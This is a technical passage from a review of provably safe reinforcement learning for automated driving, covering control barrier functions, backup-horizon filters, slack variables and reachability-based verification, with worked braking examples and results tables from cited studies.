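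A car also needs instructions for situations outside the model. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends a predefined fallback, such as braking. Cano Córdoba writes that the shield's behaviour in the CARLA work is undefined in such situations. Some of them arise from the grid itself, and finer cells make these rarer but add states. Other researchers avoid the grid by proving shields correct over continuous dynamics.

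## Proofs on vehicle dynamics: control barrier functions

A control barrier function is a function h of the vehicle's state, such as its position and speed, that is nonnegative on a safe set and negative outside it, together with a limit on how fast h may fall. A vehicle that starts in the safe set and respects this limit at every step stays in the set. The proof takes a few lines and needs no grid. It is harder to find a function for which a car with ordinary brakes can always respect the limit, and some published driving filters use functions that nobody has shown to have this property.

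### The barrier condition and its proof

Let h be the gap in metres between the ego vehicle and a stopped car. The safe set contains all states with h ≥ 0. In discrete time, the barrier condition is

h(next) ≥ (1 − λ) · h(now),

where λ is a decay rate between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.2, the gap may shrink by at most 20% per step, so a gap of 50 m may fall to 40 m, but a gap of 1 m only to 0.8 m.

To prove safety, suppose h ≥ 0 at the start and the condition holds at every step. Each step multiplies the lower bound on h by 1 − λ, so after k steps h is at least (1 − λ)ᵏh(0). This bound is never negative, so the vehicle never leaves the safe set. As with shields, the argument holds for any policy.

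The continuous-time version limits the rate of change instead, requiring dh/dt ≥ −γh for some positive γ, which gives h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−γt). Ames, Xu and colleagues developed a general form of this condition in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016). Earlier versions did not allow h to decrease at all, which would stop a car from closing in on the one ahead.

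A computer acts in steps, so a filter that uses the continuous condition makes a small error each time. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) bounded the effect of these errors for a simple model, a point that can change its velocity instantly. If each step violates the discrete condition by at most e, whatever the cause, then h can never fall below −e/λ, because at that value the condition requires h to rise by e per step, which offsets the largest possible violation. They also proved that this bound shrinks to zero as the steps get shorter.

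### Changing the action as little as possible

At each step, the filter looks for the allowed action u closest to the policy's proposal:

minimise |u − u_policy|², subject to the barrier condition and the limits of brakes, engine and steering.

In many vehicle models, the rate of change of h depends linearly on the action. The problem, which is the projection described earlier, is then a quadratic program because it minimises a squared distance under linear constraints. A computer can solve a small quadratic program in milliseconds.

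Suppose a car could set its speed v instantly. In each 0.1 s step it travels 0.1v metres, so for λ = 0.2 the condition is 0.1v ≤ 0.2h, or v ≤ 2h. At a gap of h = 8 m, the filter leaves a proposed speed of 12 m/s unchanged and reduces 20 m/s to 16 m/s.

Ames and colleagues also included the driving task in the program. In adaptive cruise control, the driver's chosen speed may be higher than that of the car ahead, so the program cannot always satisfy both the chosen speed and the safety condition. They kept the safety condition as a hard constraint and allowed, but penalized, deviations from the chosen speed.

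### Why a distance is not yet a barrier

Real cars change speed gradually. Suppose the ego vehicle drives at 20 m/s towards a stopped car, again with steps of 0.1 s and λ = 0.2, so it covers 2 m per step. The condition requires no braking while the gap is at least 10 m, because 2 m is then at most 20% of the gap. However, if the vehicle can brake at up to 6 m/s², it needs at least 20²/(2 · 6) ≈ 33 m to stop.

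At a gap of 10 m the policy may therefore keep its speed, which reduces the gap to exactly 8 m. The condition now allows at most 16 m/s, but one step of full braking only brings the speed down to 19.4 m/s. No available action satisfies the constraint, so the quadratic program is infeasible. Even if the car brakes fully from here, it hits the stopped car at about 17 m/s, or 63 km/h.

The induction is still correct, but it assumes that the condition holds at every step, and that assumption has failed. The gap is only a candidate barrier function. With a valid one, every state in the safe set has an available action that satisfies the condition.

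A smaller λ can fix the problem in this example. With λ = 0.03, the condition starts to require braking at a gap of 67 m and never requires more than 6 m/s². But 67 m is twice the distance the car needs, and this λ works only for speeds up to 20 m/s. At 30 m/s, λ would have to be 0.02, and braking would start at 150 m.

A better repair is to include the braking distance in the function:

h = d − v²/(2b),

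where d is the gap and b the strongest available braking. Its rate of change is −v − (v/b) · dv/dt. Under full braking dv/dt = −b, so the two terms cancel and h stays constant. Full braking therefore satisfies the condition in every safe state. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), a dissertation, derives the same function for approaching a wall and shows that its safe set is the largest possible. At 20 m/s it begins at 33 m.

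No such short formula is available for a car that steers between curved lane boundaries among other moving cars. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies the main challenge as constructing a valid barrier function under bounded inputs, rather than using one. The dissertation lists three premises behind any guarantee from such a filter: the function satisfies the condition with the available actions, the program stays feasible throughout the drive, and the safe set contains no collisions.

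### A road-boundary filter whose proof is conditional

*A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (Xu, Che and Alrifaee, 2025) presents a filter that keeps a vehicle between road edges of any shape. A map usually stores an edge as a chain of straight segments, and the ordinary distance to such a chain changes direction abruptly at the corners. The filter instead uses a smoothed distance, and it covers the vehicle with three circles. Acceleration and steering rate affect the distance only through its second derivative, so the barrier condition uses a second-order Taylor approximation of the distance one step ahead.

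The filter was tested on a deliberately undertrained policy in four road layouts, with five 30 s runs in each. The vehicle never hit the road edge with the filter, but without it averaged 28.6, 26.2, 11.0 and 7.0 hits per run in the four layouts. Each step took less than 25 ms.

Xu and colleagues state that the condition keeps the vehicle on the road for all time. This holds only if the program is feasible at every step, which they do not prove. They write that abrupt changes in the road can make it infeasible, especially under tight control bounds. The bounds in their tests were very loose. The simulated 16 cm model vehicle could accelerate and brake at 40 m/s², about four times the acceleration of gravity. They also set the error term of the Taylor approximation to zero, so the condition they ran is slightly weaker than the one in the theorem. The filter does not account for other vehicles.

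### What slack variables do to the theorem

An infeasible program returns no action, and a car needs one. The usual remedy is to add a slack variable s to the barrier condition:

minimise ½|u − u_policy|² + ρs², subject to h(next) ≥ (1 − λ) · h(now) − s and s ≥ 0.

This program has a solution whenever the vehicle has any available action, but the theorem requires s = 0. *Universal Barrier Functions for Safety and Stability of Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) likewise notes that slack guarantees a solution but not a safe action. In the stopped-car example, the relaxed program would return hard braking at a gap of 8 m, which looks like a normal answer, but the car would still crash.

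Slack can also weaken the filter when a safe action exists. According to the dissertation, a quadratic penalty generally leaves a little slack whenever the barrier constraint changes the action, however large the weight ρ. For example, suppose the policy proposes 20 m/s for the car that can set its speed instantly, the limit is 16 m/s, and the slack relaxes that limit directly. The optimal slack is then 4/(1 + 2ρ), so with ρ = 10 the filter outputs 16.19 m/s although 16 m/s was available.

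A weaker guarantee holds if the slack has a proven upper bound. If the slack is at most s_max per step, h stays above −s_max/λ, and adding a safety margin of that size restores the original guarantee. *V-OCBF* (2025), a method that learns barriers from recorded data, kept its slack close to zero throughout its experiments, which is encouraging but does not prove a bound. *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Balanced Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) treats the slack penalty as adjustable, since a lower weight allows larger violations in exchange for performance.

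### Keeping a manoeuvre in reserve

Another approach starts from a fail-safe manoeuvre, called the backup, and lets the policy act only while the backup remains possible. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares three such methods.

A backup barrier function uses the smallest safety margin along the predicted backup trajectory as h, and a quadratic program then adjusts the policy's action. Model predictive shielding either leaves the action unchanged or switches to the backup. It simulates the policy for one update interval followed by the backup, and switches if that plan fails. The gatekeeper method simulates the same kind of plan but searches for the longest time the policy can continue before switching. Kim and colleagues proved that, with the same model and backup, gatekeeper accepts the policy wherever model predictive shielding does.

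These methods can intervene unnecessarily because their test of the policy is whether the backup would work. In a highway simulation, the ego vehicle had a clear lane, another vehicle drove in the next lane, and the backup was a change to the empty lane beyond it. Model predictive shielding changed lanes when waiting would have made that lane change impossible, although the car could have continued in its own lane. Over five runs, the policy stayed in control 67.5% of the time with model predictive shielding, 60.8% with the backup barrier and 100% with gatekeeper. Gatekeeper had to predict up to nine seconds ahead to validate its longer plans, so it depends more on accurate predictions of the other vehicle's path.

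### The backup-horizon barrier

Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026), in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, used stopping as the backup maneuver and proved that the resulting barrier, the Backup-Horizon Control Barrier Function (BH-CBF), is valid under bounded braking and steering. The BH-CBF filters the actions of several vehicles that share one learned policy.

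In the backup, every vehicle steers towards the centre line of its route and brakes as hard as it can until it stops. The filter simulates this stop from the current state x. At each simulated step, it calculates a safety margin for every constraint, which is the distance to a lane boundary minus 2 cm or the distance to another vehicle minus 10 cm. It treats vehicles as rectangles and lane boundaries as chains of segments. The backup value B(x) of a constraint is its smallest margin during the simulated stop. A state is in the certified set if the vehicles are safe in that state and no backup value is negative.

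The filter applies the barrier condition to the backup value:

B(next) ≥ (1 − λ) · B(now).

To test an action, it simulates that action for one step, followed by the backup stop. It doesn't have to optimise later actions because the backup determines them.

The proof has two parts. First, full braking along the route always satisfies the condition in the certified set. If all vehicles begin the stop now, they follow the stop that the filter has just simulated, and after one step only the rest of that stop remains. The smallest margin over the remaining steps cannot be lower than the smallest margin over the whole stop, so B(next) ≥ B(now) ≥ (1 − λ)B(now). This holds for all constraints at once.

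Second, any action that satisfies the condition leads to another state in the certified set. The condition keeps B(next) nonnegative. The next positions are also safe, because in this motion model they depend only on the current positions, speeds and steering angles, so the simulated stop already included them. The first part then applies again, and by induction the filter finds a safe action at every later step. This property, which the plain distance lacked, is called recursive feasibility.

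This example returns to the stopped car, using λ = 0.5, as Xu and colleagues did in their main tests, and ignoring the 10 cm clearance. In their step-by-step motion model, stopping from 20 m/s takes 34.3 m, so at a gap of 40 m the backup value is 5.7 m. Holding the speed for one step lowers it to 3.7 m, which is more than half, so the filter does not intervene. At 38 m, holding the speed again would lower it from 3.7 m to 1.7 m, slightly less than half, so the filter requires gentle braking of 0.5 m/s². The required braking rises to 3.2 m/s² at about 36 m and 4.6 m/s² at 34 m, then approaches the limit of 6 m/s² without exceeding it.

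### Several vehicles and an exact check

Each vehicle has to choose its action without knowing what the others are choosing. If each tests its action against the stop it predicts for the other vehicle, both may still depart from their predicted stops at once and together use up more space than either accounted for. Xu and colleagues solved this by dividing the available space in advance.

All vehicles broadcast their states and routes once per step. Any two nearby vehicles can then compute the same pair of predicted stops and the same direction in which to measure the gap between them. Suppose these stops leave 3 m to spare at their closest point and λ = 0.5. Together, the vehicles may use up 1.5 m of this margin, so at least 1.5 m remains. The vehicle approaching the other's path might be allowed to use 1 m and the other 0.5 m. A second theorem extends the guarantee to this decentralised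 filter, for any division in which the shares add up to the total reduction allowed.

The exact conditions are too irregular for a quadratic program, so the filter first solves a linearised version with slack variables to get a candidate action. It then checks the candidate against the original conditions, without slack. If the check fails, the filter adds the violated conditions and solves again, up to three times. If no candidate passes, it switches to the backup, which always passes. The slack can therefore lead to a poor candidate but never to an unsafe action. The check accepts numerical errors of up to 0.4 mm. By the −e/λ bound, at the decay rates used, these can reduce the safety margin by at most 4 mm for a lane boundary and 8 mm for a pair of vehicles, which the clearances cover.

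### The assumptions behind BH-CBF

The guarantee rules out collisions between vehicles and with lane boundaries, for every starting state in the certified set and with no time limit. It applies only to the filtered system and depends on three assumptions.

The first concerns the vehicles' motion, which must follow a kinematic bicycle model advanced in Euler steps of 0.1 s. This model merges the wheels of each axle into one and leaves out tyre forces. In each Euler step, the vehicle moves at the speed it had when the step began. The theorem excludes collisions only at the sampling instants, and at 50 km/h a car travels 1.4 m from one to the next. In their 2025 paper on road boundaries, Xu and colleagues described the bicycle model as adequate for moderate acceleration, but the backup is full braking while steering, where the model is likely to be least accurate. The theorem also requires the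 true braking limit, which is lower on a wet road.

Second, the vehicles must start in the certified set, and the whole group must still be in that set after another vehicle appears. A car that pulls out of a hidden driveway at speed could violate this assumption before the filter can act.

The third and strongest assumption is that every vehicle cooperates, runs the filter and communicates reliably without delay. It lets Xu and colleagues prove that no collision happens, whereas Wang and Althoff could only prove that the ego vehicle does not cause one. It also removes the conflict between separate shields described earlier, because in the BH-CBF model the vehicle behind brakes too, which a human driver who looks away for a second does not do.

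### The filter tests

Xu and colleagues tested the filter on maps of a roundabout and an intersection in Aachen, Germany, with 16 and 12 simulated vehicles respectively. They took ten policies from an early stage of training, which drove fast and crashed often, and ran each on both maps with every filter, for a total of 60 one-minute runs per filter. The table shows a selection. The last column shows how often the filter switched a vehicle to the backup, per 1,000 vehicle-steps.

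| Filter | Collisions per km | Runs that left the certified set | Switches to the backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 60 of 60 | – |
| Worst one-step barrier | 1.22 | 60 of 60 | – |
| One-step barrier with the margins of BH-CBF | 0.61 | 60 of 60 | – |
| Best one-step barrier | 0.25 | 60 of 60 | – |
| Backup barrier with a fixed horizon | 0 | 14 of 60 | 3.3 |
| Model predictive shielding | 0 | 0 of 60 | 65.7 |
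| BH-CBF | 0 | 0 of 60 | 3.3 |

Every collision under a one-step filter followed a step with an infeasible program, and these filters needed slack in 18–59% of all steps. BH-CBF did better because it looks ahead to standstill. Better geometry alone is not enough, since the filter in the third row measured distances exactly as BH-CBF does. A version of BH-CBF that surrounded each vehicle with a simpler, larger shape also had no collisions and never left the certified set.

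Model predictive shielding was as safe as BH-CBF and let almost as many vehicles reach their exits, 1.18 per second compared with 1.20. BH-CBF's main advantage was fewer abrupt switches to full braking. Xu and colleagues did not test gatekeeper, which might also have reduced these switches.

The decentralised filter averaged 12.6 ms per step in these runs. In a separate test with up to 50 vehicles, it stayed well below the 100 ms limit, while a version that solved one problem for all vehicles exceeded it with 20 or more.

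The simulator uses the same bicycle model and Euler steps as the proof, and its communication is perfect, so the theorem's assumptions hold by construction. A collision would have pointed to a mistake in the proof or the code. The runs are good evidence that the program implements the theorem and that its caution adds little time, but they are not evidence that real cars satisfy the assumptions.

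### The comparison with recorded drivers

In another test, Xu and colleagues used drone recordings of 1,264 human-driven cars and vans at the same roundabout, covering 115 km. They replaced every driver with a filtered policy that entered at the recorded time and speed and followed the same route. They had trained these policies further with the filter running. No vehicle collided or touched a lane boundary, and the traffic never left the certified set.

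| | Human drivers | Filtered policies |
|---|---|---|
| Median travel time | 12.0 s | 10.3 s |
| Vehicles that stopped before entering | 13.8% | 2.0% |
| Median jerk | 0.94 m/s³ | 3.66 m/s³ |

About 90% of the time saved came before the merge into the ring. The gap at which a vehicle had a 50% chance of entering ahead of a circulating car was 3.9 s for human drivers and 1.4 s for the policies. The policies could accept such small gaps because each vehicle had the others' routes and could rely on them to brake. The filter also has no right-of-way rule, so a policy may enter and force a circulating car to slow down, in one example from 8.8 m/s to about 3 m/s.

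Xu and colleagues selected only periods without pedestrians, cyclists or other road users that they could not control. They replaced all the drivers, so no policy interacted with a human driver. The test therefore compares a fully automated roundabout with a human-driven one and provides little evidence about mixed traffic, which they leave to future work along with pedestrians and cyclists. Treated as a sample, 115 km without a collision would exclude only collision rates above about one per 38 km at 95% confidence, so the case for safety here rests on the theorem and its assumptions.

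### Training with a barrier

Because a filter does not change the policy, several researchers have also used the barrier condition during training, so that the policy learns to propose safer actions.

Xu and Alrifaee (2026), in *Beyond Safety Filtering*, turned the condition into a reward. The reward penalizes an action only if it violates the condition, and the penalty grows with the violation up to a fixed maximum. They compared this with penalties based on distance and on time to collision at a simulated intersection. Their score added a point for each vehicle that reached its exit, subtracted one for each collision and made a deduction for discomfort. Averaged over all the settings they tried, the barrier reward scored 7.2, time to collision −2.3 and distance −2.8. With the best settings, the scores were much closer, at 8.5, 7.7 and 4.5, so the barrier reward's main advantage was that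 it was easier to tune. The paper contains no theorem about the trained policy, and the penalty discourages violations without ruling them out.

That reward was based only on the next step. In the BH-CBF study, Xu and colleagues compared it with a reward based on the backup value, which penalises any action that leaves the vehicles unable to stop safely. They trained ten policies with each reward and ran them without any filter.

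| Reward | Collisions per km, training map | Collisions per km, unseen map |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 0.86 | 1.27 |
| One-step barrier | 0.71 | 1.61 |
| Backup-horizon barrier | 0.05 | 0.59 |

On the training map, the policies trained with the backup value collided far less often, while about as many vehicles reached their exits. On the other map, their collision rate was twelve times higher. The theorem for the filter holds on any map, but what the policies learned from the reward transferred much less well.

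Training with the filter switched on can leave a policy dependent on it, as noted earlier. Yang and colleagues trained a simulated point robot to reach a goal among obstacles and tested it in 1,000 random layouts:

| Training | Success with the filter on | Success with the filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Neither barrier reward nor filter | – | 51.4% |
| Barrier reward only | – | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
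| Barrier reward and filter | 99.0% | 92.7% |

When tested without the filter, the robot trained with only the filter did worse than the one trained without it. Adding a reward that penalised proposals the filter had to change removed most of this dependence. Yang and colleagues then ran policies trained this way on a humanoid robot, which avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without a runtime filter. Their theorem covers the filtered motion of the simple point model, but not a policy running without the filter.

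Xu and colleagues found the same benefit in driving. They continued training their crash-prone policies with BH-CBF switched on and a penalty for each intervention. No collisions occurred in any of the 20 training runs. Afterwards, the filter had to change 6.1% of the policies' actions, down from 13.7%. Without the filter, the policies collided 0.04 times per km, down from 0.89. That is one collision every 25 km, counting contact with lane boundaries, so these policies would still need the filter on the road.

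## Proofs over all predicted motions: reachability analysis

Reachability analysis computes every state a vehicle can reach from its current one under given limits on acceleration and steering. A filter based on it encloses all the positions that other road users could occupy over the next few seconds, and accepts a plan only if the ego vehicle stays clear of them. The filter repeats this for each new situation as the car drives, so nobody has to list the situations in advance. *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles* (Pek, Koschi and Althoff) estimates that ten road users on five lanes can form 10⁸² distinct situations, even if each variable takes only 20 values. *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (Althoff and Dolan, 2014) demonstrated an early version of such a filter in test drives at Carnegie Mellon University.

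### Enclosing the motion of one car

Suppose the ego vehicle drives at 20 m/s behind a slower car. Positions along the lane start at the ego vehicle's front bumper. The rear bumper of the car ahead is at 40 m, give or take 0.5 m, and its speed is 10 m/s. It can accelerate or brake at up to 4 m/s² and does not reverse. For an acceleration a over a time step Δt,

next position = position + speed · Δt + ½a · Δt²

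next speed = speed + a · Δt.

The lower ends of the next intervals come from the lowest position, the lowest speed and a = −4 m/s², and the upper ends from the highest values and a = 4 m/s². With steps of 1 s, this gives:

| Time | Rear bumper of the car ahead | Its speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 39.5 to 40.5 m | 10 m/s |
| 1 s | 47.5 to 52.5 m | 6 to 14 m/s |
| 2 s | 51.5 to 68.5 m | 2 to 18 m/s |
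| 3 s | 52.0 to 88.5 m | 0 to 22 m/s |

In the last step, a car that has braked throughout stops after half a second and moves only 0.5 m. The position interval has widened from 1 m to 36.5 m in three seconds.

Suppose the policy proposes to hold 20 m/s for those three seconds, which takes the ego vehicle to 60 m. The filter rejects this plan because 60 m lies inside the other car's interval, which runs from 52.0 to 88.5 m. It does so even though the plan looks safe under the most likely prediction, in which the other car keeps its speed and its rear bumper reaches 70 m. The filter accepts a plan in which the ego vehicle holds its speed for one second and then brakes at 8 m/s², because it stops at 45 m and never enters the interval.

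These filters check time intervals because a check at whole seconds could miss a collision in between. Between 2 and 3 seconds, the other car's rear bumper could be anywhere from 51.5 to 88.5 m, while the braking ego vehicle moves from 36 to 44 m. Wang and Althoff cite interval checking as an advantage over methods that check only separate instants, as the backup-horizon barrier does.

### What the prediction assumes about other road users

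Set-based prediction extends this calculation to two dimensions and to every road user nearby. Pek and colleagues assume that each vehicle

- accelerates and brakes no harder than a fixed limit;
- does not drive backwards in its lane;
- stops accelerating once it reaches a set speed;
- moves only into lanes with the same driving direction.

Each assumption shrinks the enclosure. In the example, assuming a top speed of 14 m/s would lower its upper end after three seconds from 88.5 m to 80.5 m.

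Wang and Althoff compute one enclosure from the acceleration limit and another from the lane rules, and keep only their overlap. They then remove positions too close to the ego vehicle, assuming that certain vehicles must keep a safe distance from it. The prediction therefore excludes a tailgater who hits the ego vehicle from behind. It also doesn't account for right of way, and this omission causes problems at intersections.

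If a driver breaks one of the rules, Pek and colleagues predict that driver's motion again without assuming that the driver obeys the rule. The new prediction covers more possible motions, which helps the ego vehicle react. But the vehicle verified its current plan against the earlier, narrower prediction, so the proof no longer holds once the violation begins.

The acceleration limits matter as much as the rules. In their examples, Pek and colleagues limited vehicles to 8 m/s² and pedestrians to 0.6 m/s². Under that limit, a pedestrian starting from a standstill can move at most 0.3 m in one second and 1.2 m in two. Someone who steps off the kerb at a normal walk will usually get further, and would then be outside the set meant to contain every possible motion.

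Wang and Althoff note that the computing time grows only linearly with the number of road users. The finite models behind shields grow exponentially with that number. The filter also checks one plan against all the predicted areas together, so it cannot receive conflicting commands from separate shields. However, it treats road users as if they moved independently, and in dense traffic their combined areas may leave no room for any plan.

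### The direction of each approximation

For general nonlinear systems, a program cannot compute the exact reachable set and has to approximate it. Whether the result is still a proof depends on whether the approximation overestimates or underestimates the set.

The set computed for other road users must contain every position they could reach. Any extra area reduces the free space but does not let an unsafe plan pass. The set computed for the states in which a plan may end must instead lie inside the true safe set, because every state the filter treats as permanently safe must actually be safe. Wang and Althoff replace the set of safe end states with a simpler convex shape inside it, which keeps about 92% of its area on average.

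Wang and Althoff enclose everything the ego vehicle could do with a simplified model, in which it can accelerate forwards and sideways independently. They then remove the areas that others could occupy. If nothing is left at some time step, no plan can avoid everything in the prediction, although a crash may still not happen because the other drivers may do something less extreme. If something is left, that does not prove that a safe plan exists, because the simplified model can slide sideways into a gap beside a lorry, while a real car has to steer into it. An optimiser therefore uses the remaining area only as a place to search. It must still find a trajectory that a car can drive, and the filter releases only that trajectory.

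The car will not follow the trajectory exactly, because of sensor noise, disturbances and errors in its model. Pek and colleagues therefore compute another set, which contains every position the ego vehicle could occupy while trying to follow the plan. They prove that the plan is collision-free if, at every time up to the horizon, this set does not overlap with the predicted occupancy of any obstacle. Overestimating the set does not invalidate this guarantee, because the set covers errors the car might make, not choices available to it.

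### Fail-safe trajectories and the inductive argument

*Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler et al., 2023) uses a three-state model to show that checking a few seconds ahead is not sufficient by itself. An untrusted controller can move the system from the start to a middle state, from which every action leads to the unsafe state. A filter that looks one step ahead approves the first move because the middle state is still safe. A longer look-ahead does not solve the problem, since one can always add more states that lead inevitably to the unsafe one. The filter must approve only moves that lead to a state from which a backup can keep the system safe indefinitely.

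For a car, this backup is the fail-safe trajectory. In *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, Pek and Althoff start with an intended trajectory that an ordinary planner has optimised for comfort, assuming that other traffic moves in the most likely way. They then find the last moment at which the car can still leave that trajectory safely, which they call the time-to-react. In the example above, this is just under 1.35 s, because by 1.35 s the ego vehicle has travelled 27 m and needs another 25 m to stop, and the car ahead could stop with its rear bumper at 52 m.

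The filter keeps the intended trajectory up to that moment and attaches a fail-safe trajectory to it. The fail-safe trajectory must end in an invariably safe set, which contains only states from which the car can avoid collisions indefinitely. Examples are standing still in a suitable place and following another car at a safe distance. The car may execute only combined plans that have passed the check:

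1. The car starts with a verified combined plan.
2. While it drives the first part, the filter takes new measurements, predicts again and looks for a new combined plan.
3. If a new plan passes in time, the car switches to it.
4. If not, the car continues onto the fail-safe trajectory it already has.

By induction, the car always has a verified plan. In step 3, the new plan supplies the next fallback. In step 4, the old fallback remains valid because the earlier prediction covered everything other traffic could do, including what it has done since and what it can still do. The filter never has to find a new plan in time, because one is already stored.

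The argument fails if a road user appears who was not in the earlier prediction, such as a cyclist emerging from behind a parked van. The prediction must therefore also cover places where hidden road users could be. Pek and Althoff assume that the car detects obstacles as soon as they enter its field of view.

*Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) describes a trade-off between comfort during a fail-safe manoeuvre and the likelihood of needing one. Gentle braking takes longer, so the prediction has to reach further ahead. This enlarges the areas that other road users could occupy, and the filter rejects more plans. The paper's planner reduces this effect by gradually shifting a rejected plan's acceleration towards that of the fail-safe trajectory until the filter accepts it.

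The proof must also account for computing time, because the car keeps moving while the filter works. One solution is to reserve a fixed time for the computation, enclose all the states the car could be in when that time ends, and verify plans from those states. In *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, Gruber and Althoff begin with a coarse model that gives a quick, cautious answer, and refine it if time remains. If the answer comes too late, the car follows its stored fallback, which may inconvenience the passengers but does not invalidate the proof.

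### "Safe for all time" and "legally safe"

"Safe for all time" means that at every moment the car has a verified way to reach a state in which it can remain safe. The prediction covers only a short period, 2 s in Wang and Althoff's experiments. After that, the guarantee depends on the final state, and so on the assumptions behind it, such as the braking limits in the safe-distance formula.

Legal safety rules out only accidents that the ego vehicle causes. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* presents a technique to guarantee legal safety in any urban traffic situation, provided that other road users follow traffic rules. Pek and Althoff see a practical benefit in this limit, because if a collision occurs, the records can show that someone else broke the rules.

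Legal safety also does not mean that the ego vehicle obeys every traffic rule. A filter that checks only for collisions does not enforce speed limits or red lights unless someone adds those rules to the specification. Passive safety, a related property, requires only that the ego vehicle is standing still when a collision happens. Krasowski and colleagues describe legal and passive safety as weakened specifications that researchers use because no car can prevent every accident that others might cause.

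### Reachability filters for learned policies

In 2020, Krasowski, Wang and Althoff applied the method to lane changing. The policy chose high-level actions, such as changing lane or going straight, in traffic recorded on German motorways. For each action, a planner generated trajectories of up to 2.7 s, and the filter appended full braking to check that they ended in an invariably safe state. The filter masked every action without a safe trajectory. If no action was left, a verified cruise controller took over.

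In 2022, Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff extended the design to three intersections in Aachen. The 64 actions were a fail-safe action and the 63 combinations of three lane choices, three directions at the next intersection and seven accelerations. The fallback was either to brake to a standstill or to accelerate out of the intersection and then stop. The filter let the ego vehicle enter an intersection only if no other vehicle could reach the part on its path while the ego vehicle was there.

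*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis* (Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues, 2022) handles continuous acceleration and steering. Its filter computes the reachable set with the action left as a variable. Suppose a car at 20 m/s chooses an acceleration u for one second, and disturbances can shift it by up to 0.5 m. It will then be at most 20 + u/2 + 0.5 metres from its starting point. If an obstacle could be at 18 m by then, u must be at most −5 m/s². The filter can get this constraint from the set and project the policy's proposal onto the permitted actions. In two dimensions, the formulas contain products of steering and acceleration. The permitted actions can also form separate regions, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right, so the filter needs an optimiser that can choose between regions.

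The table gives the results on test scenarios. The motorway and intersection figures compare policies trained with and without the filter, counting only collisions that the ego vehicle caused. The last row is for a single policy, trained without the filter and tested in 2,000 scenarios.

| Test | Collisions, no filter | Collisions, filter | Goal reached, no filter | Goal reached, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
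| Motorway, network with memory | 1.3% | 0% | 95.0% | 87.5% |
| Motorway, network without memory | 0.8% | 0% | 97.1% | 75.4% |
| Intersection, Bendplatz | 4.1% | 0% | 65.9% | 29.9% |
| Intersection, Frankenburg | 7.2% | 0% | 44.4% | 25.3% |
| T-junction, Heckstraße | 1.4% | 0% | 75.0% | 28.8% |
| Mixed scenarios, projection | 0.5% | 0% | 95.4% | 96.3% |

At the intersections, the filter made the car so cautious that it missed its goal in about seven out of ten scenarios. To find the cause, Krasowski and her co-authors trained policies with only one part of the filter at a time. At Bendplatz, the policy with only the lane checks reached its goal in 75.8% of scenarios, more often than the unfiltered policy, and collided in 1.9%. The policy with only the intersection check reached its goal in 43.3% and collided in 4.5%. The intersection check ignores right of way, so the car waits for others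 that would have to yield to it. Adding right-of-way rules would let the car move, but the guarantee would then depend on other drivers yielding.

The intersection data was also favourable to the filter. Krasowski and her co-authors removed pedestrians and cyclists, assumed nothing was hidden from view, and left out scenarios that did not begin in an invariably safe state. They also excluded a fourth, more complex junction, where the filtered car mostly stopped.

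On the motorway, the filtered policies drove at nearly the same average speed as the human drivers they replaced. The policies were more cautious in dense traffic, where the predicted areas left little free space. The recorded cars could not react to the ego vehicle, so the test cannot show whether real drivers would have made room for it.

The motorway policies trained with a filter came to depend on it, like the point robot trained only with one. When Krasowski, Wang and Althoff switched the filter off, these policies collided in 23% and 27% of test scenarios, compared with about 1% for policies trained without it. With the filter added after training, the latter policies reached the goal in 87% of scenarios without causing a collision, matching the better of the two policies trained with the filter. A training step took 5.46 s with the filter and 0.112 s without it, so training with the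 filter took 16 times as long even though it needed only a third as many steps.

The projection filter avoided all ten collisions without making the car miss its goal more often, but its guarantee is weaker. It checks only the next 0.8 s and does not require the plan to end in a safe state. A car at 30 m/s that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 3.75 s to stop, so the filter could approve an action after which a crash is unavoidable. The absence of collisions is therefore partly empirical. Kochdumper and colleagues acknowledge this limit and propose adding a fail-safe planner or requiring each plan to end in a safe state. Their optimiser took 43 ms on average, with the reachable sets computed in advance. They also tested the filter on a small racing car, using disturbance limits estimated from recordings of that car, and the filtered policy avoided an obstacle that the unfiltered policy hit.

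Wang and Althoff later combined continuous actions with an invariably safe final state. A policy trained with their filter never caused a collision or left the road during training. However, the filter took 473 ms on average, while the car was supposed to replan every 400 ms. A simulation can be paused until the filter finishes, but a real car would often have to continue on its old plan. Wang and Althoff expect to save time by removing the Python parts of the program.

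More recently, Lin and colleagues used set-based prediction and fail-safe trajectories in SanDRA to check manoeuvres that a language model proposes.

### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

The methods so far work forwards from the current state. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability works backwards from the collisions, as the computation of a shield does, but with continuous states and a safety margin instead of a yes-or-no label. Let l(x) be the margin in state x, for example the distance to an obstacle, with negative values for a collision. V(x, k) is the smallest margin over the next k steps if the ego vehicle acts as well as possible and everything outside its control turns out as badly as possible. It starts with V(x, 0) = l(x), and each further step follows from

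V(x, k + 1) = min{ l(x), max over u of min over w of V(next state, k) },

where u is the ego vehicle's action and w stands for disturbances and the actions of others. If V is negative, the ego vehicle has no action that guarantees escape. These states form the backward reachable set. In continuous time, the recursion becomes a partial differential equation, from which the method takes its name.

The result contains both the largest possible safe set and the best response in each state, so it needs no separately designed fallback. But in most cases a computer has to store V on a grid. With 100 points per dimension, the grid needs 10,000 values for position and speed along one lane, and 100 million for a car with two position coordinates, a heading and a speed. Two such cars have eight dimensions and need 10¹⁶ values, more than any computer in a car can store.

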